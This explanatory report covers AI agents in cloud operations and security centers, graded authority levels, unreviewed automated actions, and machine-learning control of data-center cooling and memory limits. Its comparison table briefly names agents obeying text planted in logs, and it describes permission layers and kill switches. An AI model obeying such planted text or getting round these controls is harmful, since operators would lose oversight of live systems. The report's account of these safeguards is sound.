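# AI agents in cloud operations and security operations centers

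## Cloud operations, security operations centers and the levels of AI authority

Cloud operations is the work of keeping online services running on computers that an organization rents from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. Security operations is the work of watching an organization's machines, networks and user accounts for attacks and stopping those that get through. Both depend on the records computers keep of their own activity, which are far too long for anyone to read in full. Ordinary software has long sorted these records and made routine repairs. Engineers are now adding AI agents, which pursue a goal over several steps and choose each query or action based on what they have found so far. An agent might investigate why a website has slowed down or whether a login came from a thief. Some agents can then restart the server or lock the account themselves.

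### The cloud and its control plane

A cloud provider and its customers divide the work of running the machines. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sets out one such division. AWS is responsible for everything from the physical security of the data center up to the virtualization layer, the software that divides one physical machine into several rented ones. A customer who rents a virtual machine manages its operating system, including security patches, along with the applications and firewall settings. With a more packaged service, such as file storage, AWS runs the operating system too, and the customer manages only its data and the permissions on it. An AI agent can therefore work for a customer, with access to one company's resources, or for the provider, possibly with access to systems that many companies share.

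Cloud operations teams and security operations centers both make changes through the control plane, the interfaces for creating, inspecting, changing and deleting cloud resources. The data plane does a service's everyday work, such as reading and writing files. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* gives the example of launching a virtual machine, where a single request makes the control plane find a physical host with room, allocate network interfaces, prepare a storage volume, generate credentials and add firewall rules. Because control planes have so many components, they are statistically more likely to fail than data planes. Administrators also exercise their power through the control plane. Depending on its permissions, an agent may be able only to inspect databases, or it may be able to delete one with a single request.

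The people who respond when something breaks are often called site reliability engineers, Google's title for engineers who keep its services available. They take turns on call. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes after an alarm for services that users see directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. The shorter time is needed because a service that promises 99.99% availability may be down for only about 13 minutes in a quarter. The engineer first does triage, deciding whether the alarm is real and how urgent it is, then works toward a repair and calls in other teams if necessary. An incident takes six hours of work on average, including the diagnosis, repair, bug fixes and written review, so Google sets a limit of two per 12-hour shift. Fatigue and habit also affect the work. When the same alarm sounds for the fourth time in a week and an outside system caused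 the first three, an engineer is tempted to blame that system again without checking.

### What a security operations center does

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its authority to interfere with other people's computers comes from written documents. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit MITRE, recommends a charter, signed by executives, that sets out what the SOC may do. The SOC is often separate from the team that runs the services. *To SOC or not to SOC*, written by David S for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this keeps the people who manage a system apart from the people who check its logs. An AI agent that did both jobs would remove that separation.

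*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or imminently threatens information or systems, or one that breaks the law or security policy. An alert is a notice from software that an event may belong to an incident. Many alerts turn out to be harmless, and a single incident can trigger a series of alerts.

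Most of a SOC's alerts come from two kinds of software. One is the SIEM (security information and event management), which collects security logs and lets analysts search them. It compares the logs with rules and with a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something stands out. It can only detect events in the logs it receives. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) describes an organization that connects only 10 of its 12 directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts, and so misses events on the other two. If the rules are too loose, analysts get so many false alarms that they start to miss real ones, while rules that are too strict let attacks through without an alert.

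Endpoint security software runs on each computer and records activity, blocks attacks and accepts remote commands. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House memorandum on US agencies' adoption of this software, describes the main type as combining continuous monitoring with rule-based automated response. MITRE rates data from the computers themselves as generally more informative about an intrusion than data from network traffic. Microsoft lists remote commands to isolate a device from the network, scan it, collect evidence from it, and stop it from running any program that Microsoft has not signed.

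Many SOCs connect these tools to another layer that runs playbooks. "Playbook" is the security field's name for a runbook, a written or coded procedure for handling a known kind of incident. A playbook can quarantine a machine, block traffic or revoke a user's credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured playbook may treat regular behavior as an attack and cut off people doing their jobs.

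### One fault and one stolen account

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in running online services, divides incident handling into six stages: detect, triage, localize, diagnose, mitigate and learn. Its example of a fault shows how many decisions lie between the first signal and the repair.

A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps data in a temporary store with no size limit. Memory fills up. The program pauses more and more often to clear space, payments slow down, and the checkout service repeats the requests that got no answer. The repeats add traffic, which slows everything further, until response times break the service's target and an alarm goes off. The alarm is automatic, triggered by a rule whose threshold an engineer chose long before. The on-call engineer decides that the alarm is real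 and urgent, and then has to decide where to look. The evidence can mislead, since repeated requests can make a healthy component look worse than the faulty one. The engineer compares the time when memory began to grow with the record of recent releases and concludes that the new version is the cause.

The repair also involves a choice. Restarting the service may lower response times for a while, but the fault remains. A rollback removes the fault by returning the system to its state before the release. Somebody then has to decide that the incident is over. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when response times and the backlog of waiting requests are both acceptable again. In the last stage, the team decides how to prevent the fault from recurring, perhaps by adding a test for memory growth.

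Even simple software can make any of these decisions. According to AWS, during an outage in October 2025 an automatic clean-up process deleted a plan of network addresses without any human decision. It deleted the plan because it was many generations old, but the plan was still in use. Every address for a major database service in Northern Virginia disappeared at once, and systems that needed to connect to it began to fail. The deletion also blocked later automatic updates, so operators had to repair the damage by hand.

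The response to a stolen account follows a similar course. Suppose an attacker tricks an accountant into typing her password into a fake login page, signs in as her at three in the morning and starts downloading files. The SIEM links the login to the downloads, a rule matches, and an alert reaches the SOC. An analyst decides whether to pursue it, since the accountant might just be traveling. If the analyst closes the alert, no setting changes on any machine, but the attacker stays in and probably nobody looks again. If the analyst keeps it open, the next step is to decide whether the facts meet the organization's criteria for an incident and how it ranks against the others in the queue. Nelson and colleagues describe the judgments of risk and priority as perhaps the most critical decision points in the process.

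The analyst then has to find out how far the attacker got, because a superficial search can leave the intruder active in other accounts. Containment means cutting a device or account off from the rest of the network to stop an attack spreading. Deciding when to do this is difficult, because watching the attacker for a while yields evidence, but the attacker may use that time to break into more systems. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organizations consider automating some containment, and recommend that staff still be able to choose containment actions manually. After containment, the team disables the stolen login and removes anything the attacker left behind. The accountant gets a new password, and someone confirms that her account works normally before closing the incident.

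The two cases differ in how people discover mistakes. If a restart doesn't fix the payment service, the problem still shows on the charts where it was first detected. But if an analyst wrongly closes an alert, there may be no further sign of trouble until the damage appears.

### Five levels of authority

Zhao and colleagues grade systems by authority, which they define as the strongest behavior a system performs without a new human decision. They wrote the scale for service operations, but its definitions apply to a SOC with little adjustment.

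| Level | What the system may do | What people still do | Cloud example | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act | Ranks services by how likely each is to hold the fault | Scores logins by how unusual they are |
| L1: copilot | Retrieve, summarize, explain and recommend | Choose the evidence and carry out every step | Summarizes the payment fault and suggests a rollback | Summarizes the accountant's alert and suggests a password reset |
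| L2: read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries | Approve conclusions and make all changes | Checks memory use, then release records, and names the bad release | Searches the SIEM for the attacker's address in other accounts |
| L3: supervised operator | Prepare a limited action, or execute it after explicit approval | Approve the action | Rolls back the release once an engineer agrees | Disables the account once an analyst agrees |
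| L4: bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out pre-approved, reversible actions | Set the policy and review exceptions | Rolls back any release that breaks the response-time target | Isolates any laptop that shows signs of ransomware |

L3 fits the definition a little awkwardly, since an L3 system prepares a change alone but waits for a human decision before taking the action that gives the level its name. The important boundary for this subject is between L3 and L4, where a person moves from approving actions to approving rules. L4 covers only reversible actions from an approved list, and Zhao and colleagues require the system to try a change on a small part of the service first, check the result afterwards, and have a kill switch. The scale has no level for an agent that may do whatever it judges best.

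An agent's authority is separate from its capability, which is how well it can do the work. An agent that finds the cause of every fault within a minute is still at L2 if it has read-only access. A ten-line script that restarts a server whenever memory runs out acts without anyone's approval and without diagnosing the fault. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates capability on a separate five-level scale, on which C3 corresponds to a junior operator and C4 to a senior one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) divides the permission to make changes into permission to propose a change and permission to execute it, so a system may be allowed to draft a new network configuration but not to apply it.

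Zhao and colleagues build the same separation into their formal description of an agent. At each step, the agent may choose a query, a test, an action, an escalation to a person, or a stop. Any action it chooses must belong to the set permitted without a new human decision. More evidence can reduce the agent's uncertainty about the cause, but only a change in policy or permissions can enlarge that set. Improving the model therefore does not give the agent more authority, though its authority can increase suddenly if an administrator edits a permission. Most of the language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues surveyed had no power to change anything.

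*From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026) divides the running of cloud networks into five generations, and in its account AI started with less authority than the fixed rules that came before it. In the third generation, fixed rules trigger actions automatically within set bounds. In the fourth, AI recommends actions and a human approves them. Only in the fifth do AI agents act without approval of each action, while people set policy and audit the results.

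### Unreviewed actions

An unreviewed action is a change to a system, or the closing of an alert, that no person approved individually beforehand. The definition covers conventional automation as well as AI, so it includes the deletion in the AWS outage. It excludes running a search, writing a summary and drafting a change.

An action counts as reviewed only if a person approves it individually. If an analyst looks at the evidence on one laptop and agrees to isolate it, that isolation is reviewed. If a security manager approves a playbook in March that isolates any laptop showing signs of ransomware, and the playbook isolates 60 laptops by December, all 60 isolations are fully authorized but unreviewed. The manager judged a type of situation in advance and never saw the particular machines, one of which may have belonged to a surgeon in the middle of an operation. Organizations can extend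 such approval to outsiders. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering advance permission for internet and cloud providers to contain certain attacks automatically on a customer's behalf.

The definition includes closing an alert because of what happened to the accountant. An agent that reads logs and marks alerts as harmless changes nothing on the computers it watches, so it could be classed as a read-only investigator on Zhao and colleagues' scale. In practice, though, it has decided that no one will investigate. An action is also unreviewed if the system announces it and proceeds unless someone objects within ten minutes, because silence is not approval. The same is true if an engineer checks the change the next morning, however carefully, because it has already taken effect.

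Some cases are still unclear. An engineer who starts a script that restarts 400 servers has approved one action if we count commands, or 400 if we count machines.

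## Fixed runbooks, learned models and AI agents compared

Three kinds of software can make decisions about repairing a fault or stopping an attack. A fixed runbook follows steps that someone wrote in advance. A learned model produces a score or a forecast from patterns in past data. An AI agent picks its next step based on what it has found so far. Any of the three can be allowed to change a live system, but people have to check each one differently.

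| | Fixed rule | Learned model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A few chosen measurements or alert details | Large volumes of logs and measurements | An alert, plus whatever the agent looks up |
| What comes out | An alarm or a preset action | A score, label, ranking or forecast | A query, test, action, call for help or decision to stop |
| Who wrote the decision | The rule's author | Nobody directly: it follows from the training data and a threshold that a person set | Nobody directly: people set the goal, tools and permissions, and a model picks each step |
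| How to test it beforehand | Create each condition and check the response | Score it on past data that it did not learn from | Replay old incidents, break a test system on purpose, or let it watch live incidents without acting |
| How it breaks | A situation arises that the author did not foresee | The system changes and the training data no longer describes it | It settles on a plausible wrong cause, follows outdated instructions or obeys text planted in a log |

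### Fixed rules

The simplest fixed rule is a threshold alarm, which goes off when a measurement such as response time crosses a limit. Other rules change the system. Many of them run inside Kubernetes, open-source software that Google released in 2014 for running applications across groups of machines. An engineer declares a desired state, such as five running copies of a payment service, and programs called controllers keep comparing it with the actual state and correcting any difference. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat. If a machine running two of the copies fails, Kubernetes starts two more on other machines without an engineer having to step in.

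An engineer can also tell Kubernetes to restart a program that is still running but no longer responds. Under the default settings in Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, it checks the program every 10 seconds, waits one second for an answer and restarts it after three failures in a row. Another rule, the autoscaler, adds copies of a program when demand rises and removes them when it falls. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the formula:

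desired copies = current copies × (measured load ÷ target load), rounded up

If four copies run at 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the autoscaler calculates that six are needed. It repeats the calculation every 15 seconds. By default, it ignores differences of less than 10% and removes copies only down to the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes. Without these rules, it might keep adding and removing the same copies, a fault called flapping.

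No one approves these restarts and additions individually. Rules like these were changing live systems this way long before language models were allowed to.

In security, the software that runs playbooks is called SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response. According to IBM's *What is SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response)?*, the research firm Gartner coined the name in 2015 for products that merged three earlier kinds of security tool. When an organization writes a SOAR playbook, the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that security staff choose which steps to automate, platform engineers design the automation, developers work out how it might affect the organization's own software, and lawyers or compliance staff look at the legal risks. However, *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) finds that most playbooks in use are ordinary prose in Word files, PDFs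 and internal wikis, which software cannot execute. A SOC with a playbook for every common attack may therefore still carry out each step by hand.

A fixed rule is easy to test because it responds the same way each time the same conditions arise. A team can stage an attack, see which accounts the playbook locks, and expect the same result from a real attack that looks the same. But rules can fail in situations the team didn't test. The Kubernetes documentation warns that badly set restart checks can spread a failure. An overloaded program answers too slowly, fails its check and restarts, and the remaining copies have to take its traffic, so they may fail too. *AgentSOC* (2026), which describes a prototype security agent, criticizes fixed playbooks for failing to distinguish between high-impact and low-impact interventions, such as cutting off the payroll server and cutting off a spare laptop.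 A SIEM query can also fail unnoticed if the network has changed since someone wrote it, because the query may return nothing and staff can mistake that for a lack of suspicious activity.

### Learned models

A learned model can weigh far more signals than an engineer could write rules for. DeepLog, one of the systems in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, learns the usual order of events in a log and flags departures from it. Other models learn how hundreds of measurements normally move together. Most of these models only produce a score, and a person sets the threshold for an alarm.

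Some learned models trigger actions. Narya predicts failures that would affect virtual machines and takes preventive steps from a small approved set. Its operators measured the results in production over 15 months. In the literature they reviewed, Zhao and colleagues found no other system with a controlled measurement of production outcomes, including the language-model systems they audited. Data centers also use learned models to control cooling and schedule computing jobs.

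To test a detector, engineers run it on past data kept out of its training and calculate its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, and its recall, the share of real faults or attacks that it caught. Both figures depend on how the engineers count detections. One common method credits a detector with catching an entire hour-long fault if it flags any single moment of it. Zhao and colleagues list this among the practices that have made weak detectors look competitive.

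A learned model's good results on old data may not last, because a new software version can change the format of the logs and make ordinary events look unusual. The training data may also contain the problem the model is supposed to find. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that if an attacker is already inside a network while a team works out what normal activity looks like, the team may accept the attacker's activity as normal. A model trained on the same records can also classify that activity as normal.

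### AI agents

Zhao and colleagues write an agent's decision at a given moment as follows:

d ~ π(B, O, G, K, T, P)

Here d is the decision and π is the agent's method of choosing. The method takes six inputs: the causes the agent considers possible (B), everything it has observed (O), a map of which services depend on which (G), operational knowledge such as runbooks and past incidents (K), the tools it can use (T), and the organization's policies and permissions (P). The tilde means the choice involves chance, so the same evidence may lead to a different step on another run. After each step, the agent adds what it found to O, revises B and chooses again.

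A second condition is that any change to the system must be of a kind approved in advance. For a payment service, the approved changes might include restarting one copy of the service and rolling back the latest release, but not deleting the database. An administrator could take rollbacks off the list for a busy sales weekend, and the agent would then have to ask a person before making one.

The formula describes how an agent should work, but a language model does not automatically meet either condition. It may settle on its first plausible explanation, so Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping a separate record of the competing causes and the evidence for each. Software outside the model must also block any action that is not in the permitted set.

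Agents are the hardest of the three to test beforehand. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) contrasts them with coding agents, which can run a program's tests and see at once whether a change worked. Operations has no equivalent test. An agent can replay old incidents, but the records contain only the evidence people collected at the time and can't show how the system would have responded to a different repair.

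Researchers therefore break test systems on purpose. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults per run into working applications, with an average of about six active at once. It tested ten methods, ranging from a rule-based runbook to coding agents, and the best scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often grouped the right alerts together and found the fault, but they rarely repaired it in time. The deadlines were tight because each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes and the agent started work once every two minutes.

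### The payment service under each approach

In the payment example, a new release fills the service's memory, the service slows down, and the checkout repeats its requests. Faults like this are common. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of high-severity incidents.

Suppose the memory takes 40 minutes to fill. The program then pauses long enough to fail three health checks, and Kubernetes restarts it about half a minute after the trouble starts. The restart empties the memory and payments speed up again, but the cycle repeats about 36 times a day. If the response-time alarm requires five minutes of slow payments, it never goes off. The Kubernetes documentation recommends such restarts to keep a program available despite its bugs, but each one may interrupt payments in progress, and the team may not learn that the release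 is faulty. An autoscaler that responds to memory use would also hide the fault, by adding more copies with the same leak.

An engineer could write a better rule that rolls back any release if response times break the target within the first 30 minutes. That rule would miss this leak, which takes 40 minutes to show. A two-hour window would catch it, but would also undo good releases whenever an unrelated fault slowed responses during that time.

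A learned detector might detect the unusual memory growth after ten minutes, well before any customer notices a problem. It could also wrongly rank the checkout as the most likely cause because of its repeated requests. If the release changed the wording of the payment service's logs, a log detector may flag thousands of harmless lines. Someone still has to connect the memory growth to the release and decide what to do.

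An agent can look for that connection itself. It might start with three possible causes: a rush of customers, a slow database and the new release. Traffic records show that the number of customers is steady and that the repeated requests began after the slowdown, so the slowdown caused them. The database is answering at its usual speed. Memory use began to grow two minutes after the release, which points to the new version, but the crude rollback rule also relied on timing alone. A better test is to compare copies of the service. If memory use is flat in copies still running the old version under the same traffic, the release is very probably the cause.

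The agent also has to check whether a rollback is safe. The release may have changed how the database stores payments, in which case the old version might misread them. Another service may already depend on a feature that the rollback would remove. If the agent finds neither problem and is permitted to perform rollbacks, it can roll back one copy, watch that copy's memory use and then roll back the rest. Otherwise it should hand the evidence to an engineer.

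### A comparison on six alerts

Comparisons of rules and language models on the same security alerts are still small. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) compares a set of fixed rules with a triage system built around Mistral, a language model light enough to run locally. Both had to escalate or close six synthetic alerts: an attempt to exploit a flaw in web software, repeated password guessing, a database attack, a known malicious file, a suspicious browser identifier and a scan for open network ports. Both also received information about how important each machine was and whether the threat was already known.

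Neither system raised a false alarm, so both had a precision of 1.00. The rules had a recall of 0.75 and the language model had a recall of 1.00. Simulated triage time fell from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes. Lazer and colleagues conclude that language models can reduce missed detections without losing precision.

Six alerts cannot support that conclusion. With so few, a recall of 0.75 must mean that the rules caught three of four real threats. The systems therefore differ by one alert, and one more rule might have closed the gap. A system that misses half of all attacks would still catch four out of four about once in every 16 trials. The precision figure rests on two harmless alerts. A system that wrongly escalated one harmless alert in ten would get both right 81% of the time, yet in a busy SOC it would overwhelm analysts with false alarms. The researchers also gathered the evidence for the language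 model to judge, so the experiment barely tested whether an agent can investigate.

Odmark and colleagues tested whether an agent does better when it can consult reports on past incidents. Their early small-sample estimates overstated the effects about threefold. In a controlled test with 60 runs, the average gain was 3.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why deployed systems combine them

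The three approaches suit different amounts of work. A large service produces log lines far faster than a language model can affordably read them, and Zhao and colleagues find specialized models preferable for scoring logs continuously. In the AgentSOC prototype, the language model took 480 milliseconds on average to respond. That is fast enough for an incident that unfolds over minutes, but at one log line per call, sequential calls would process only about 180,000 lines a day. Language models are more useful once a detector has narrowed the search. COLA, a system that groups related alerts, uses statistical correlation for the easy cases and sends only the ambiguous ones to a language model.

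Familiar problems seldom need an investigation. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) describes sending known failures to fixed rules and keeping agents for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context. Written procedures can also improve agents. In a test that Zhao and colleagues report, an agent that followed standard operating procedures located the fault 64.01% of the time, compared with 35.50% for an agent without them. Conversely, in Argos, which Lazer and colleagues describe, a language model writes detection rules that engineers can read before using them.

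Fixed rules also limit the damage an agent can do. In the SRE-Marathon tests, a layer of rules checked the target of every change an agent requested and blocked forbidden operations. AgentSOC sends high-risk actions to a person for approval.

A combined system makes it harder to say how much the AI did. In the payment example, a threshold alarm might start the process, a learned detector might find the memory growth, an agent might attribute it to the release, and a fixed script might roll the release back. The log would record that the script made the change, although the agent made the key decision.

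## Machine-learning control of data-center cooling, scheduling and capacity

Machine-learning models were changing settings in data centers years before companies gave AI agents access to live systems. By 2018 Google was using one to control cooling equipment directly, and by 2020 it was using others to set memory limits for much of its software. These systems have a narrow goal, such as using less electricity, and can adjust only a few settings. Their task is easier than investigating a fault, but no one approves their individual decisions.

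### The cooling control loop

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Cooling takes around 30–40% of the energy in a typical data center, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In a common design, fans push cold air into the aisle in front of the servers, and hot air exits into the aisle behind them. Air handling units blow the hot air across pipes of cold water. The warmed water flows to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, and to cooling towers, where evaporation carries the heat away.

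Most sites run this equipment with simple feedback. An engineer chooses a setpoint, such as a target air temperature. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller then adjusts a fan or valve based on how far the reading is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Operators tune these controllers by hand and run them cautiously to prevent overheating, as *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* notes, and running them this way uses more energy.

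A learned controller usually sits above the ordinary ones and picks their setpoints. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe Google's version, which repeats four steps every five minutes:

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling plant.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
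3. The software throws out combinations that break a safety limit or whose effects are too uncertain, and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data center's local control system checks those settings against its own limits and applies them.

Operators can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the site to its ordinary rules. If the AI system breaks a safety limit, the site switches back automatically, and gradually enough to avoid a sudden jump in the settings. The local check protects the site from a bad prediction, but both checks may rely on the same sensors. If a thermometer reads two degrees too low, both could approve a setting that leaves the servers too warm.

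At one decision every five minutes, a plant gets up to 288 unreviewed decisions a day.

### From recommendations to direct control

The first version of Google's cooling-control system, in 2016, only recommended actions. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*, the system's networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, and Google reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves, which makes this an L1 system on Zhao and colleagues' scale.

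The operators who reviewed the system's advice learned some useful habits from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether automation could give them the savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the system was applying its own settings in several data centers, within limits the operators set, which puts it at L4.

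Gamble and Gao report that electricity used per unit of cooling improved by 12% when direct control began and by around 30% nine months later. They attribute the further improvement to the growing supply of training data. However, they compare the plants with their own performance before AI control, so a mild year or a repaired chiller could account for part of the gain. A fairer test would alternate between the old and new controls under similar conditions.

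### Tests against ordinary controls

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, came closer to such a test on one Google server floor. Its PID controllers worked independently, so some air handling units could run at full capacity while others did little. The researchers replaced them with one controller that set the fan speed and water valve of every unit together. It predicted conditions with a linear equation:

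x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

Here x stands for the temperatures and air pressures, u for the fan and valve settings, and d for things the controller can't change, such as the heat from the servers. Each time step is 30 seconds, so the prediction uses data from the past two and a half minutes. The controller plans a series of settings that keeps x near its targets while using little fan power and water. It carries out only the first step of the plan, takes new readings and plans again. This method is called model-predictive control.

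The system learned the values of A, B and C by varying the fans and valves at random, within a safe range, for three hours. A second model, trained on a week of ordinary operating records, had control costs about 7% higher despite using 56 times as much data. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records contained little information about the effects of changing the settings.

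With the same temperature target as the PID controllers, the new system cost 6% less to run. A version that directly controlled the air temperature in front of the servers cost about 9% less. The samples are small, and the 6% figure compares one day of the new system with one week of the old. The PID controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) gives the saving as 17.9%. That figure comes from the formula the controller was minimizing, which Lazic and colleagues say only approximates the dollar cost. The 2026 paper also cites Lazic and colleagues as criticizing Google's 40% claim for lacking peer review and being impossible to reproduce. The paper by Lazic and colleagues doesn't make that criticism, although Google's announcements do omit the details another team would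 need to repeat the work.

The most careful comparison took place outside data centers. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller at a university and at a complex of shops, apartments and a clinic. Reinforcement learning means learning from the results of actions which choices bring the most reward, in this case the lowest energy use. Every five minutes the controller considered about 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks predicted the effects of each one, and the controller applied two rules:

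- Keep a combination only if μ_c + α·σ_c ≤ u.
- Among those left, normally choose the one with the lowest μ_E + α·σ_E.

In the first rule, μ_c is the networks' average prediction for a quantity with a safety limit, such as a water temperature, and u is the limit. σ_c is the spread between their predictions, and α sets the weight of that spread. The second rule makes the same adjustment for energy use, E. If the networks' predictions for a setting differ, the controller treats that setting as riskier and more energy-intensive. It occasionally tries an uncertain setting to gather data.

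An early version of the model predicted energy use well, but its predictions did not depend on the settings it was supposed to choose. The old controller had rarely changed those settings, and the weather and the demand for cooling explained nearly all the variation in energy use. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the fault. The engineers found it by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction moved in the right direction.

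The learned controller and the existing rules alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared the two systems over hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy than the rules at the university and 13% less at the complex, and stayed within the safety limits about as often. The engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so the saving at an average building might be larger. The saving was smaller on hot days with heavy demand, when the equipment was near full capacity and the controller had fewer options.

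Meta trains its controller in a simulator instead because, according to Meta (2022), a single miscalculation during an experiment on a live site could cause a power loss. The simulator calculates how a building responds to weather, server load and settings, so the model can be trained on conditions missing from the records and on new buildings that have no records. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021, in which the model directly sets how much air the fans supply. Fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4% on average. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its airflow, so supplying about 7% less air would save 20% of the energy.

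| System | What it sets | Compared with | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling plants, Gamble and Gao | Plant settings | The plants' earlier performance | 12%, later about 30%, of electricity per unit of cooling |
| Google server floor, Lazic and colleagues | Fan speeds and water valves | Hand-tuned PID controllers | 6–9% of the floor's cooling cost |
| Two commercial sites, Luo and colleagues | Chiller plant settings | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% of plant energy |
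| Meta pilot region, Meta | Supply airflow | The building's usual settings | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water |

The percentages apply to different parts of the cooling system, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The two tests against working controls found savings of roughly 6–13%, and I expect a well-run site to save in that range rather than 30% or 40%.

Learned cooling control is still new to some operators. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a proof of concept due to start in July 2026. Liquid-cooled AI servers link cooling more closely to computing. NVIDIA (2026) sells software that coordinates cooling, computing and power supply, including during a coolant leak.

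### How a scheduler places jobs

A cluster scheduler decides which machine runs which program. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's scheduler, Borg, which manages clusters of roughly 10,000 machines. An engineer submits a job, such as a search service, that runs as many identical copies called tasks, and states how much processor time and memory each task may use. Borg finds machines with that much unreserved capacity. If there are none, it can remove less important tasks to make room.

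A task that exceeds its processor limit may slow down, and one that exceeds its memory limit may be stopped immediately, which is called an out-of-memory kill. Engineers therefore reserve more than they need, and the unused part is called slack. Google charges its internal teams for what they reserve, but the charge has little effect because a crash is worse for a team than paying for some idle memory.

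Autopilot sets the limits automatically. Its simpler method records each task's peak memory use in five-minute windows and halves the weight of a reading every 48 hours. By default, it bases the limit on the 98th percentile of this record for large jobs and on the recent maximum for small ones, then adds a 10–15% margin.

The machine-learning method runs many small models with different margins and different rates of forgetting. Each looks for the limit with the lowest cost:

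cost = w₁ × overruns + w₂ × underruns + w₃ × change

Overruns are readings above the limit and underruns are readings below it. "Change" is 1 if the limit would move and 0 otherwise. It is included because moving the limit can force a task onto another machine. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect the importance Google gives each problem. For each job, Autopilot uses the model that would have performed best on that job's history.

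This works because a memory record shows how almost any other limit would have performed. Processor use is harder to learn from. A program held back by its limit records low use, so a forecast based on that record can recommend a limit that is still too low.

Google tested new versions of Autopilot in simulation, then ran them without applying their recommendations, then used them to control a small share of jobs. It then rolled them out fully, one cluster at a time, with hours between clusters. By 2020, jobs managed by Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of the resources used across Google's machines.

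### Memory saved and tasks killed

Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot. The jobs' unused memory reservations fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Counted across all the jobs, days with at least one out-of-memory kill fell from 348 in the month before the switch to 48 in the month after. Some of the drop in kills may simply be because Autopilot moved nearly all these jobs from hard limits, which kill a task as soon as it goes over, to soft limits, which allow some excess while the machine has memory to spare.

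The table shows the gains and risks of tighter limits for a hypothetical service with 700 tasks, each using 5.4 GB of memory, on machines with 350 GB available. It uses the average slack and kill rates that Rzadca and colleagues measured for jobs with soft limits.

| Who sets the limit | Limit per task | Slack | Machines needed | Tasks killed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | 10 GB | 46% | 20 | 13 |
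| Autopilot, simpler method | 7.8 GB | 31% | 16 | 1.4 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 7 GB | 23% | 14 | 9 |

Switching from the engineer's limit to the simpler method frees four machines and reduces kills. Switching from there to the machine-learning method frees two more machines but adds about eight kills a day. A service with 700 tasks can easily tolerate that because the other tasks take over the work, but a program that runs as a single copy can't. The engineer's row looks bad partly because people seldom update limits as demand grows. Jobs with erratic memory use may also be more likely to stay under manual control, which would make engineers look worse than they are.

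Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times as often as people do. In a sample of 10,000 jobs with manual limits, engineers made 334 changes in a month. At 300 times that rate, Autopilot would make more than 3,000 a day.

Those changes can hide a fault or expose one. Rzadca and colleagues describe a job whose new release leaked memory, much like the payment service. Kills set off an alarm at about 17:30, and the on-call engineer didn't manage to raise the limit until 19:30. Autopilot would probably have raised it in time to prevent the kills. The team would then have had longer to find the leak, but no alarm to alert them to it. In another case, Autopilot's tighter limits led to repeated kills, and the team blamed Autopilot for weeks before finding a rare bug in its own program.

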